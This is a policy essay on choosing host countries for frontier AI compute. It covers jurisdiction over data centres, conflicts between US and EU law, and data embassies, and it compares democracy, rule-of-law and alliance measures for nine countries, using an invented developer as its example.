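# Criteria for Choosing Which Countries Host Frontier AI Development

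## What is being located, who decides, and whose law applies

Frontier AI development is the training, testing and running of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. It depends on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house and power them. Companies build these data centres in many countries, and each host country gains some power over the AI inside them. Its courts can give orders to the data centre's operators, its officials can grant or refuse an electricity connection, and its police can enter the site.

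Governments, companies and researchers disagree about which countries should host frontier AI development. One proposal is a shared-values test, meaning any rule that admits or ranks host countries by their political and legal principles. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends a version of this test. It argues that democracies should keep the lead in hosting because the hosts will shape who controls AI and what values it contains. Other people care more about protection against spies and missiles, whether outsiders can inspect a developer's work, or who gets to use the finished systems, and these concerns may favour different countries. The dispute became practical in May 2025, when President Donald Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and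 Saudi Arabia, both monarchies.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the first paper of a planned series, asks which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions, and under what conditions. That is a better question than "where should AI be built?" because a frontier AI project is rarely in one place.

### One project, four countries

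Larkfield, an invented developer, has its board and registered office in the United States. Most of its researchers work in London. It trains its models near Abu Dhabi, in a building that belongs to an Emirati investment fund, on chips that an American cloud company owns and runs. It serves its finished models to European customers from a second data centre near Paris, where the same cloud company rents a hall from a French landlord.

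| Layer | Where Larkfield has it | What a state gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation and head office | United States | Power over the company itself: directors, accounts, contracts |
| Research staff | United Kingdom | Power over the people and their know-how, through visas and employment law |
| Training cluster | United Arab Emirates | Physical reach over the chips, the training data and unfinished models |
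| Inference cluster | France | Physical reach over the service and over customers' stored requests |
| Model weights | UAE and France, one copy in each | A chance to copy the model |
| Owner of the building | An Emirati fund; a French landlord | Influence over the lease and over entry to the site |
| Owner and operator of the chips | An American cloud company | Power over whoever holds the passwords |

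Training makes a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Brookings notes that inference works better close to users, because distance adds delay, while a training run depends much less on location. So Larkfield has a reason to train near cheap power and serve its customers from Paris.

Sites that only run inference are sensitive too. The Paris machines need a copy of the model weights, the file of numbers that is the trained model, to answer anyone, and whoever copies that file has the model. Developers also use inference for their own research, and Brookings counts research inference as part of frontier development. A government that allowed only inference abroad might therefore have allowed most of what it was worried about.

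Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Renting also lets people use a supercomputer from another country. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, warn that a supercomputer's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many are open to remote customers through the cloud. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, a podcast episode from October 2026, co-host Aqib Zakaria estimated that China could access almost a million H100-equivalents in data centres in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely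 used AI chip.) That is about as much computing power as he attributed to all the Chinese-designed chips inside China. According to Epoch AI, US export controls generally permit such remote use, subject to end-use restrictions and checks against sanctions lists. Counting these chips by location would therefore credit Thailand or Malaysia with computing power that goes to whoever rents it.

### Where the compute is

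By every available count, the United States has most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI put the American share of the performance of GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips) at about three-quarters in May 2025, with China second at 15%. The European Union had less than 5%, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They add that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one Indiana site that Amazon built for the developer Anthropic.

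Those figures are more than a year old. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, is that 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The difference between this 10% and the earlier 15% does not show that China's share fell, because the older figure describes clusters that Epoch AI could identify, while the newer one describes where chips went over several years.

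The yearly figures show the trend better. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, puts the American share of new compute at roughly 60 to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. New compute has so far become more concentrated in the United States, despite the attention the Gulf agreements attracted.

The largest sites show the same pattern. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 hyperscale AI data centres were in operation or under construction in July 2026, and that China had three of the top 60. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. But the sites in Liang's count make up only about 27% of the world's deployed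 AI compute, so a rule that covered only giant sites would miss most of it.

The figures for China are less reliable than those for the United States. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Epoch AI separately estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips, but that figure excludes smuggled chips. Even a large upward correction would leave the United States far ahead, though it could change estimates of how much China depends on foreign chips.

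### Who chooses the country

No single body can decide alone where Larkfield's clusters go. The developer and its cloud company pick a site, but the home government can block the project by stopping the chips from leaving, and the host country can block it by refusing land or power.

Companies choose locations mostly for commercial reasons. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes cloud providers as acting on economic logic rather than national security priorities, so they tend to build where power is cheap, infrastructure hurdles are few and incentives are generous. Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that the motive is economic, but find in their financial model that speed of construction matters more than any of these factors.

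Home governments intervene chiefly through export controls, which limit the countries and companies that may receive chips and technology. These controls have begun to cover who uses the chips as well as where they go. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a US rule of January 2026 that sets more flexible licence terms for certain advanced chips. To get a licence under those terms, exporters must identify their customers' remote end users located in listed countries of concern.

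A home government can also restrict the finished model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday, and it was offline by Friday. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* attributes this to a private letter from the US Commerce Department that restricted access from other countries and possibly by foreign nationals inside the United States. Some details of the letter were still unreported when the episode came out, so the department's exact legal theory is hard to know. Still, a country that hosts an inference cluster for an American model should probably not assume that Washington will always let the model run there.

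Hosts can attract developers with energy, quick permits, fast connection to power and government subsidies, according to Brookings, which adds that Gulf states can also invest their sovereign wealth directly in AI infrastructure. Saudi Arabia was making an offer of this kind in September 2026, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026). Hosts can also refuse, and the government that blocks a frontier cluster may be a county board rather than a national one. Some American counties have moratoriums on new data centres, and Brookings reports bipartisan bills for statewide ones.

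This division of power affects what a shared-values test could achieve. If Larkfield turned down a country on principle, it would bind only itself, and a competitor might take the site. The US government can bind every American developer, along with many foreign ones that need American chips. A prospective host can also apply its own values test when it decides whose companies to let in.

### Territory, nationality and effects

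Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make, apply and enforce rules over a person, thing or place. International law recognises several grounds for claiming it, three of which matter most for data centres.

- **Territory.** A state has authority over what happens on its soil. France can regulate the Paris cluster because the cluster is in France.
- **Nationality.** A state has authority over its own citizens and companies, even for what they do abroad. The United States can regulate Larkfield and the cloud company in Paris or Abu Dhabi because both are American.
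- **Effects.** A state can claim authority over conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects within its borders. If a criminal used Larkfield's model to disable a hospital's computers in Munich, Germany could claim authority although no part of the project is there.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, treat effects as part of the territorial principle, since the harm occurs on the state's territory. The two are worth separating here because a state that relies on effects usually has neither the building nor the company within its reach.

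All these claims can be valid at the same time. In the Munich case, France, the United States and Germany would each have a respectable argument, and international law has no fixed rule for which claim takes priority.

A state can pass laws that apply to data centres abroad, but its police cannot enter one without the host country's consent. It has to enforce those laws through people and assets within its reach, such as a company's head office, a bank account or a director who lives in the state. The host can seize the servers, but it may have no way to make an engineer in another country hand over the passwords.

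### The operator as a jurisdictional hook

Richardson and colleagues set out to measure how far the nationality principle extends American authority into other countries' data centres. They start with the operator, the company that runs a data centre or provides cloud services from it. Lennart Heim and colleagues had earlier proposed that governments use operators to record who uses compute, check whether AI companies keep their promises about that use, and enforce regulations. If the operator has its headquarters in the United States, the American government has a legal basis for imposing these duties on it even when the data centre is in Chile. Richardson and colleagues call this a jurisdictional hook, meaning a legal basis for a government to claim authority over matters it otherwise couldn't regulate.

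To find out who operates what, the researchers next searched for projects in 193 countries, starting with a standard question to the AI search tool Perplexity and then reviewing every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. They did not count a company as an operator if it supplied only money or hardware. Because chip counts are public for few projects, they used investment value as a stand-in for compute.

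American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects, which made up 5% of the total value.

The last step adds the two kinds of claim together. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, had estimated that 54% of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States, where American authority is territorial. Of the remaining 46%, American companies operate about 48%, where the claim rests on nationality. That gives

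0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

or about 76% of global compute capacity within reach of some American legal claim. With the AI-only share of 56% in place of 48%, the result is 80%.

These figures were published as an initial estimate, and data collection stopped in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements. No operator was identified for 36% of the value, and the formula in effect places all of it outside American reach. Among projects with a known operator, the American share is about 75%, so the 48% figure could easily be too low, though missing data on Chinese projects bias it upward. The 54% figure covers data centres in general. If one replaces it with Epoch AI's figure of 72% for the American share of AI compute and keeps the AI-only operator share, the same formula gives 88%. This is only a rough check because it mixes two unlike datasets, but it suggests that 76% does not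 exaggerate the American position in AI specifically.

Many governments pay for domestic data centres in the name of digital sovereignty, the idea that a state should control its own digital environment. Yet the researchers could confirm domestic operators for only 11% of the value and foreign operators for 53%. The 53% seems to include Chinese companies that operate inside China, so the true foreign share is probably a little lower. A country can host a data centre, with the jobs and electricity use it brings, while another country has jurisdiction over the company that runs it.

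Richardson and colleagues distinguish a government's claim from its control. Whether a government can compel access to data or restrict the use of chips depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing agreements with the host. American reach also has gaps, since the dataset includes more than $10 billion of projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. For those projects, the United States would have to rely on the chips themselves. Every AI project for which the researchers could find the information used American-designed GPUs.

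### Two laws over one data centre

Two such claims could conflict at Larkfield's Paris cluster. The CLOUD Act, a US law of March 2018, allows American authorities to demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even when the data are stored outside the United States, as ActuIA, a French AI news site, explains. That claim is based on nationality, while the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is based largely on territory. Under Article 48 of the regulation, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data has force in the EU only if it relies on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty, unless the regulation offers another ground for the transfer.

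Suppose an American court orders the cloud company to produce the requests that staff at a French ministry typed into Larkfield's model. The company stores the data in Paris and the passwords in Seattle. If no agreement or other legal ground permits the disclosure, the company breaks European law by complying and American law by refusing.

On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's explicit agreement. He conceded that he could not, according to PPC Land and a later parliamentary question in the French National Assembly. Microsoft also said at the hearing that it would challenge an American demand for European data but would comply if a court left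 it no choice, according to Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*.

The testimony is evidence of a legal exposure but does not establish that any such transfer took place. The exposure extends well beyond one company, since Amazon and the other American cloud providers are under the same law. *Not sovereign*, from heise online, makes this point about the whole of the EU.

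When an operator cannot obey both states, it will most likely obey the one that can hurt it more. For an American company, that is usually the United States, where it has its headquarters and its directors live. France could fine the company or shut it out of public contracts, which is serious but survivable. This may be why the French debate has turned to the choice of operator. A French Senate report from the 2025–2026 session treats reliance on foreign cloud providers as a risk to data sovereignty, because the large ones are subject to laws with extraterritorial reach. The deputy who raised Carniaux's answer in the National Assembly wanted the state to move to French cloud services. Both complaints are about who operates the servers, which are already in France.

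France and the United States are also allies, and both have elected governments and independent courts, but their laws conflict because each country protects its own citizens and investigations. Brookings notes that even close allies may have legal and intelligence frameworks that do not fit American interests, including rules that data must stay in the country. Richardson and colleagues note that China, too, compels its companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Common values might make a conflict of laws easier to negotiate, but they do not prevent it.

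### Data embassies

Some governments have tried to settle the conflict in advance with a data embassy, or digital embassy, which is a facility that the host country agrees to treat as under another state's law. In the standard example, Estonia keeps backup copies of important state records in a Luxembourg data centre under a 2017 agreement, and Luxembourg treats that space as inviolable, much as it would the rooms of an embassy. The site is still Luxembourg's territory, but Luxembourg has given up the right to enter and search it without Estonia's permission.

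Saudi Arabia has proposed a broader "data center embassy" initiative, which its finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, presented at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2025. The government then published a draft Global AI Hub Law for public consultation. Tayara's approving 2025 opinion column, *Saudi Arabia is pioneering the data center embassy model*, describes a framework that would give designated data centres sovereign status through arrangements with foreign states, large cloud companies and other providers.

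The Estonian precedent only partly supports this. Estonia stored copies of its government's records in Luxembourg, a friendly country, so that the state could keep operating if something happened at home. A frontier cluster, by contrast, belongs to private companies and draws hundreds of megawatts. Luxembourg also has little reason to want Estonia's land register, while a host with AI ambitions could have a strong reason to want a copy of frontier model weights.

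*Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI* (Li and Mueller, 2026), written for the World Economic Forum, describes a new effort to draft a global framework for digital embassies, which the Forum announced in January 2026. Li and Mueller think any such arrangement must answer several questions that are still open: whose law prevails when rules diverge, what happens if a government invokes emergency powers, who may physically enter the building, and how a guest country could leave the arrangement.

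An agreement of this kind binds only the two parties. If Estonia hired an American company to run its servers in Luxembourg, the United States would keep its claim on that company, since Luxembourg cannot sign away American rights. The host also still controls the ground, the power supply and the police, and decides whether engineers get visas and whether replacement chips clear customs. Brookings adds that no agreement with a host can guarantee the physical safety of the machines, which a third country may attack.

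If the Emirates granted Larkfield's training site this status and placed it under American law, Emirati officials would need permission to enter, and American judges would hear disputes over the data. But the site would still get its electricity from an Emirati supplier. If the Emirati government ordered that supplier to cut the power, Larkfield's lawyers might well prove that the government had broken the agreement, but the cluster would have no power during the dispute.

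## What "shared values" can mean as a test for a country

Someone who wants frontier AI kept in "countries that share our values" may mean that the host should have courts that will hear claims against the government and a government that obeys their judgments, hold real elections, be bound by human-rights treaties, be a military ally, or have endorsed certain principles about AI. The test about courts would matter to Larkfield, for example, if the power went off at its site near Abu Dhabi. Many countries pass some of these five tests and fail others, so the phrase "shared values" alone does not specify which test to apply.

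### Liberal democracy

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) defines liberal democracy in two parts. The electoral part requires free, fair and recurring elections in which every adult can vote, parties can form and compete, and the winners actually hold power. The liberal part adds checks on the executive by the legislature and the courts, and a rule of law that protects equal civil liberties. The report comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project whose institute is at the University of Gothenburg.

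The clearest evidence that a country meets the electoral part of the test is a government that loses an election and leaves office. India's government did this in 1977, and several later ones have done it since. Singapore's People's Action Party has governed since 1959, so nobody has seen whether it would leave after a defeat, but that doesn't show it would refuse. Botswana's ruling party had governed for 58 years when it lost the election of October 2024, and it handed over power within days. A test that required a past handover would have excluded Botswana until then, even though its institutions were the same before and after the election.

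For this reason most raters look at smaller pieces of evidence, such as whether officials censor newspapers or whether the legislature investigates ministers. V-Dem asks researchers who know a country well to score such items, typically with five or more people scoring each one. It then combines the scores into indices that run from 0 to 1.

### Thin and thick rule of law

The rule of law means that public, stable laws bind the government, and that independent courts apply those laws to it as they do to anyone else. Legal philosophers disagree about whether the laws must also be just.

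In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller argued that a legal system has to avoid eight failures, which he illustrated with an imaginary King Rex. Rex decides each dispute as it comes, without general rules. He keeps his rules secret, applies them to the past, and writes them so obscurely that nobody understands them. Some of them contradict each other, some demand the impossible, and he changes them so often that nobody can plan. When he finally gets the rules right, he ignores them in judging cases. Joseph Raz, in *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977), added institutional requirements, including independent judges, fair hearings, and courts that can review what officials do and that people can use without ruinous cost or delay.

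The thin version of the rule of law concerns how a state makes and applies law and leaves open what the law is for. Raz compared it to the sharpness of a knife, which is useful whatever the owner wants to cut. He accepted that an undemocratic state that denies human rights could, in principle, satisfy it better than a Western democracy.

Tom Bingham, formerly Britain's senior law lord, defended a thick version in *The Rule of Law* (2010). He kept the requirements of clear laws and fair trials and added adequate protection of fundamental human rights and compliance with international law. On his view, a state that savagely persecutes part of its population does not observe the rule of law, even if it follows its own laws.

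Suppose a host passes a law that makes every AI company report users who insult the head of state. The law is clear and public, it applies only to future insults, and independent judges hear appeals. This law could satisfy the thin test, and Larkfield's lawyers would know exactly what the company had to do. The thick test would reject it because it punishes speech.

The two tests also require different evidence. Evidence for the thin test would be published permit rules, official decisions that come with reasons, and court judgments against ministries that the ministries then obeyed. The thick test would also require evidence of how the state treats journalists, prisoners and minorities, including people who have no dealings with any AI company.

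Thin legality can also hold inside one district of a country but not outside it. Abu Dhabi has a financial free zone whose courts apply English common law directly and employ senior judges from Britain and other common-law countries. If Larkfield's lease named those courts, a dispute with its Emirati landlord would probably get a careful and independent hearing. But a criminal investigation would go to the ordinary authorities, because federal criminal law still applies inside the zone. Whether the UAE has the rule of law may therefore depend on whether the case is a rent dispute or a police search.

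### Binding human-rights commitments

The third test is what a state has promised other states. The main global treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers free expression, privacy, fair trials and arbitrary arrest. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, India and Hungary are parties to it. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. Singapore, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have never joined.

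Ratifying a human rights treaty is weak evidence of shared values, since North Korea has done so too. A stricter test is whether an injured person or company can take the state to a court outside its control, and whether the state must obey the ruling. The UK, France and Hungary pass because the European Convention on Human Rights lets individuals and companies bring cases against them at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose judgments bind them. The United States fails because it accepts no comparable court, so American officials who call for shared values probably don't have this test in mind.

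Even a binding judgment works only if the state is willing to carry it out. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Russia to pay about €1.9 billion to the former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the Russian authorities had dismantled. Russia refused. The Council of Europe, which runs the court, expelled Russia in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. A good check on this test is therefore the state's record of carrying out judgments against it.

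### Strategic alignment

Strategic alignment is a country's reliability as a partner in security and foreign policy, whatever its form of government. It isn't really a value, but people confuse it with shared values because officials often call allies "like-minded".

The clearest evidence is a mutual-defence treaty, which the UK, France and Hungary have with the United States through NATO. The United States also gives some countries lesser titles. It named India a major defence partner in 2016 and the UAE in 2024, and in November 2025 Trump announced that Saudi Arabia would become a major non-NATO ally. These titles make it easier to buy arms and train together, but they don't commit the United States to defend the country. Singapore has no defence treaty with the United States either, though it has let American forces use its bases since 1990. The United States has at times sorted countries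 into official tiers based partly on ties like these.

Conduct matters as well as treaties, and the two can conflict. India buys Russian air-defence missiles, and Hungary, a NATO member, signed a public-security agreement with China in February 2024. For an AI cluster, the useful evidence would be narrower, namely whether the country enforces export controls on chips, shares intelligence about theft, and keeps companies with ties to a rival's army away from sensitive sites.

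### Common principles for AI, and why declarations sort badly

The fifth test is based on what a country has agreed to about AI, not on its constitution. The test is easy to apply because several international texts already exist and their lists of supporters are public. But it rules out few countries, because nearly all of them are on those lists.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Under the principles, the people who build and run AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and make their systems transparent, secure and accountable. Countries outside the OECD can adhere, as Egypt and Singapore have. When the OECD revised the principles in May 2024, they had 47 adherents, including the European Union but not China.

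In June 2019 the G20, a forum of large economies, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, including the line about democratic values. As G20 members, China and Saudi Arabia have therefore endorsed respect for democratic values in AI, along with the United States, the UK, France and India.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, secured agreement from an even wider group of countries. Its 193 member states, including China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Under the Recommendation, AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 but gave notice in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

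At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises serious risks from frontier AI and promises cooperation on them. The signatories included the United States, the UK, France, India, Singapore, China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Hungary did not sign in its own name, although the EU did, so a test of shared values based on these signatures would favour China over Hungary. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China, France and India signed the closing statement, while the United States and the UK declined.

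These texts are easy to sign because none of them sets a duty that an outsider could measure or creates an inspector. A government can also interpret "human rights" or "fairness" in its own way and still consider itself compliant. A country may be missing from a list because it quarrelled with the organisation or was not invited. A declaration that both a liberal democracy and its main rival have signed is almost useless as a test of shared values.

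Domestic law is better evidence because it can be enforced, but its content matters too. The EU's AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring and allows large fines for companies that break its rules. China's binding measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". A checklist that awarded a point for binding AI law would not distinguish between the two.

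### The Council of Europe's convention

The closest thing to a binding international version is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The convention requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people a remedy when AI violates their rights.

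The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, the UK and the EU signed that day, along with Israel, Norway, Georgia and a few smaller states, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. France and Hungary take part through the EU's signature. A state must ratify the treaty, not just sign it, to be bound by its duties, and the treaty enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The Council's treaty office lists both signatures and ratifications, and a host test should use the ratifications.

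Even for a state that has ratified, the duties have large gaps exactly where frontier AI is concerned.

- A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although such activities must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions.
- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is mostly outside it too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
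- For private companies, a party may choose between applying the convention's principles directly and taking "other appropriate measures".

Larkfield uses its training cluster almost entirely for research and development on systems that nobody can use yet. If the host's intelligence service wanted access to the weights, it would presumably cite national security. The convention would cover more of the activity at the Paris site, where customers use a finished model, but it creates no court where Larkfield or its customers could bring a complaint.

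The convention is also a poor test of countries that have not signed it. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-members that helped to negotiate the text could sign at the start. Others need an invitation, which the Council can issue only after the convention is in force. India and Singapore did not help to negotiate it, so their missing signatures are not evidence of their views on AI.

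### Nine countries on the same measures

The table below compares nine countries on three sets of ratings and one question about alliances. The first column of figures shows results from the Rule of Law Index 2026 by the World Justice Project (WJP), an American advocacy group. The figures come from The Straits Times' *S'pore rises to 14th spot in global rule of law ranking* (2026), The Indian Express' *WJP Rule of Law Index 2026* (2026) and Freedom Bunker's *Rule Of Law Is Quietly Eroding Across Europe, Even In The Nordics* (2026). These sources give ranks out of 143 for some countries, scores from 0 to 1 for others, and no figure for the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

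The two freedom columns are from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*, which gives up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. The three democracy columns are from Nord and colleagues and describe the end of 2025. Throughout the table, higher scores and lower rank numbers are better.

| Country | Rule of law (rank or score) | Freedom, total (of 100) | Political rights (of 40) | Liberal democracy (0–1) | Elections only (0–1) | Courts, checks and liberties only (0–1) | Security tie to the United States |
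|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30th | 81 | 32 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.75 | – |
| United Kingdom | 0.778 | 92 | 39 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.90 | NATO ally |
| France | 0.716 | 89 | 38 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 | NATO ally |
| India | 88th (0.48) | 62 | 31 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.58 | Defence partner, no treaty of defence |
| Singapore | 14th | 48 | 19 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.77 | Bases open to US forces, no treaty of defence |
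| Hungary | 0.500 | 65 | 24 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.67 | NATO ally |
| UAE | – | 18 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.26 | Defence partner, no treaty of defence |
| Saudi Arabia | – | 9 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.18 | Major non-NATO ally, no treaty of defence |
| China | 92nd | 9 | −2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 | Rival |

(China's negative score is possible because Freedom House deducts points from governments that deliberately change the ethnic make-up of a territory.)

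Suppose Washington admitted any host that does at least as well as the United States. On total freedom score or liberal democracy, the UK and France would pass and the other six would fail. On courts, checks and liberties alone, Singapore would also pass, scoring 0.77 to the United States' 0.75, though that gap is well within the margin of error. Singapore would pass easily on the WJP index, where it also ranks above the UK and France. (Singapore is 14th, behind New Zealand, Australia and at most 11 European countries, while the UK is 13th within Europe.) If Washington instead required a defence treaty, Hungary would pass, but Singapore and India would fail.

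The UAE, Saudi Arabia and China score far below the rest on both sets of democracy and freedom ratings, so a values test based on either would exclude all three under almost any threshold. The WJP index ranks China only four places below India, although the two countries are 53 points apart on the Freedom House scale. This is probably partly because the WJP index averages eight factors, including order and security, so a state can offset weak rights with low crime. The averaging also makes the overall rank a poor guide to any single factor. The United States, for example, ranked 27th overall, but 20th for open government and 42nd for fundamental rights (World Justice Project, 2025).

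Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, so a rule that admitted only liberal democracies in their sense would exclude the country where most frontier AI already is. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-offs between such categories arbitrary and point out that countries on either side may be quite similar. V-Dem gives the United States a score of 0.57, with a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62. If the threshold were 0.6, one couldn't tell with any confidence which side the United States was on.

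### Singapore

Singapore is hard to classify because its courts rate better than its politics. The Straits Times reports that the WJP index ranks it first in the world for order and security and second for absence of corruption. A foreign company with a contract dispute there can expect a quick and competent judge. But the People's Action Party won 87 of 97 elected seats in May 2025, and a 2019 law lets any minister order a correction to an online statement that the minister considers false. The recipient can appeal to the courts but usually has to publish the correction first.

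V-Dem's liberal democracy index combines these two sides with a formula, given in the project's codebook. Write E for the electoral score and L for the score for courts, checks and liberties. Then

liberal democracy = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

The last term multiplies the two scores, so good courts add less where elections are weak. For Singapore, E is 0.43 and L is 0.77. Raising 0.43 to the power 1.585 gives about 0.26, so the three terms are roughly 0.07, 0.19 and 0.10, for a total of 0.36. With the same L and the American electoral score of 0.74, Singapore would get about 0.59, slightly above the United States.

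Multiplying the two parts is reasonable for an index of liberal democracy, which requires both. But it makes the index a bad substitute for a test of courts. A company that wants to know whether a Singaporean judge would protect its lease would learn more from L, and still more from the cases.

Some scholars doubt that the thin rule of law can be separated so neatly from political freedom. Jothie Rajah, in *Authoritarian Rule of Law* (2012), argues that Singapore's governments used properly enacted statutes to narrow the space for criticism and gained legitimacy from the country's reputation for legality. If she is right, Singapore's high scores for the thin rule of law come partly from the same system that earns it low scores for political freedom. This would matter little to Larkfield in a dispute over rent, but it would matter more if a minister ordered the company to change its model's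 answers to Singaporeans' questions about an election.

### India

India is almost the reverse case, though Freedom House and V-Dem, which claim to measure much the same thing, disagree about how good its elections are. Freedom House gives India 31 of 40 for political rights, one point below the United States and 12 above Singapore. V-Dem gives its elections 0.38, slightly below Singapore's 0.43, and Nord and colleagues count India as an autocracy.

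The gap exists partly because V-Dem's electoral index includes freedom of expression and association, which Freedom House counts mainly under civil liberties, where India gets 31 of 60. Raters also weigh the same events differently. In the 2024 election, the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party lost its parliamentary majority, accepted the result and had to govern with allies. One rater may see this as proof that elections still constrain the Indian government, while another may give more weight to the pressure on newspapers and opposition politicians before the vote.

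India's courts are just as hard to summarise. In February 2024 the Supreme Court struck down a scheme of anonymous political donations that had mostly benefited the ruling party, which shows that it can defy the government. Yet Indian courts have a backlog of around 50 million cases, and Raz's thin version of the rule of law requires courts to decide cases without excessive delay. If Larkfield took nine years to win back its power supply, its chips would be obsolete by then.

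A test based on elections might admit India and exclude Singapore, while a test based on courts would more likely do the opposite. Anyone who wants to admit or exclude both countries needs a further reason, such as strategic alignment, and should state it openly.

### Whose politics does an index carry?

Governments with poor scores often reply that the scores are political. In a 2022 working paper for the Indian prime minister's economic advisory council, Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora argued that indices such as V-Dem's and Freedom House's depend on a few unnamed experts' answers to subjective questions, yet feed into measures with real financial effects, such as sovereign credit ratings. If such an index also determined which countries may host frontier AI, a few academics would in effect be making industrial policy for other countries.

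This claim has some basis. According to Pew Research Center, V-Dem surveys scholars and country experts, and Freedom House relies on the views of local experts. Freedom House is independently run but has historically received US government funding, which Trump sharply reduced, according to AFP. The maker of an index also chooses what goes into it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, publishes its own rule-of-law index. In the 2021 edition, the weight of each component varied from country to country because of how the index handled missing data.

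It is less clear that the bias favours Washington. Freedom House lowered the United States' score by three points in its latest report, citing gridlock in Congress and unilateral executive action among its reasons. Among the countries it rates Free, only Bulgaria fell as much. V-Dem recorded a much larger American fall. A critic can answer that these raters dislike Trump. Using several experts per question doesn't fully address that worry, since five professors with the same outlook can make the same mistake. But according to Nord and colleagues, 61% of V-Dem's raters were born or live in the main country they rate, so they are not all distant observers.

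In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at facts that need little judgement, such as whether incumbents lose elections. They found little sign of the worldwide decline in democracy that expert ratings showed. They suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic, although such simple counts could also miss subtler forms of decline. Their result suggests that small changes in an index shouldn't decide whether a country qualifies as a host, but a gap as large as the one between France and Saudi Arabia would remain after any plausible correction for the experts' pessimism.

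Official assessments don't avoid politics either. The European Commission publishes a yearly report on the rule of law in the EU, and it has a reason to be polite because it must work with the governments it grades. Its July 2026 edition described a "broadly positive trajectory". Pech (2026) notes in *Pangloss in Brussels* that the Commission has used nearly the same phrase every year since 2023, and argues that its claims do not survive close scrutiny. The report did still find significant shortcomings in Hungary's justice system and its fight against corruption, according to HVG's *Politico* (2026), a Hungarian news item.

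### Narrow questions about law

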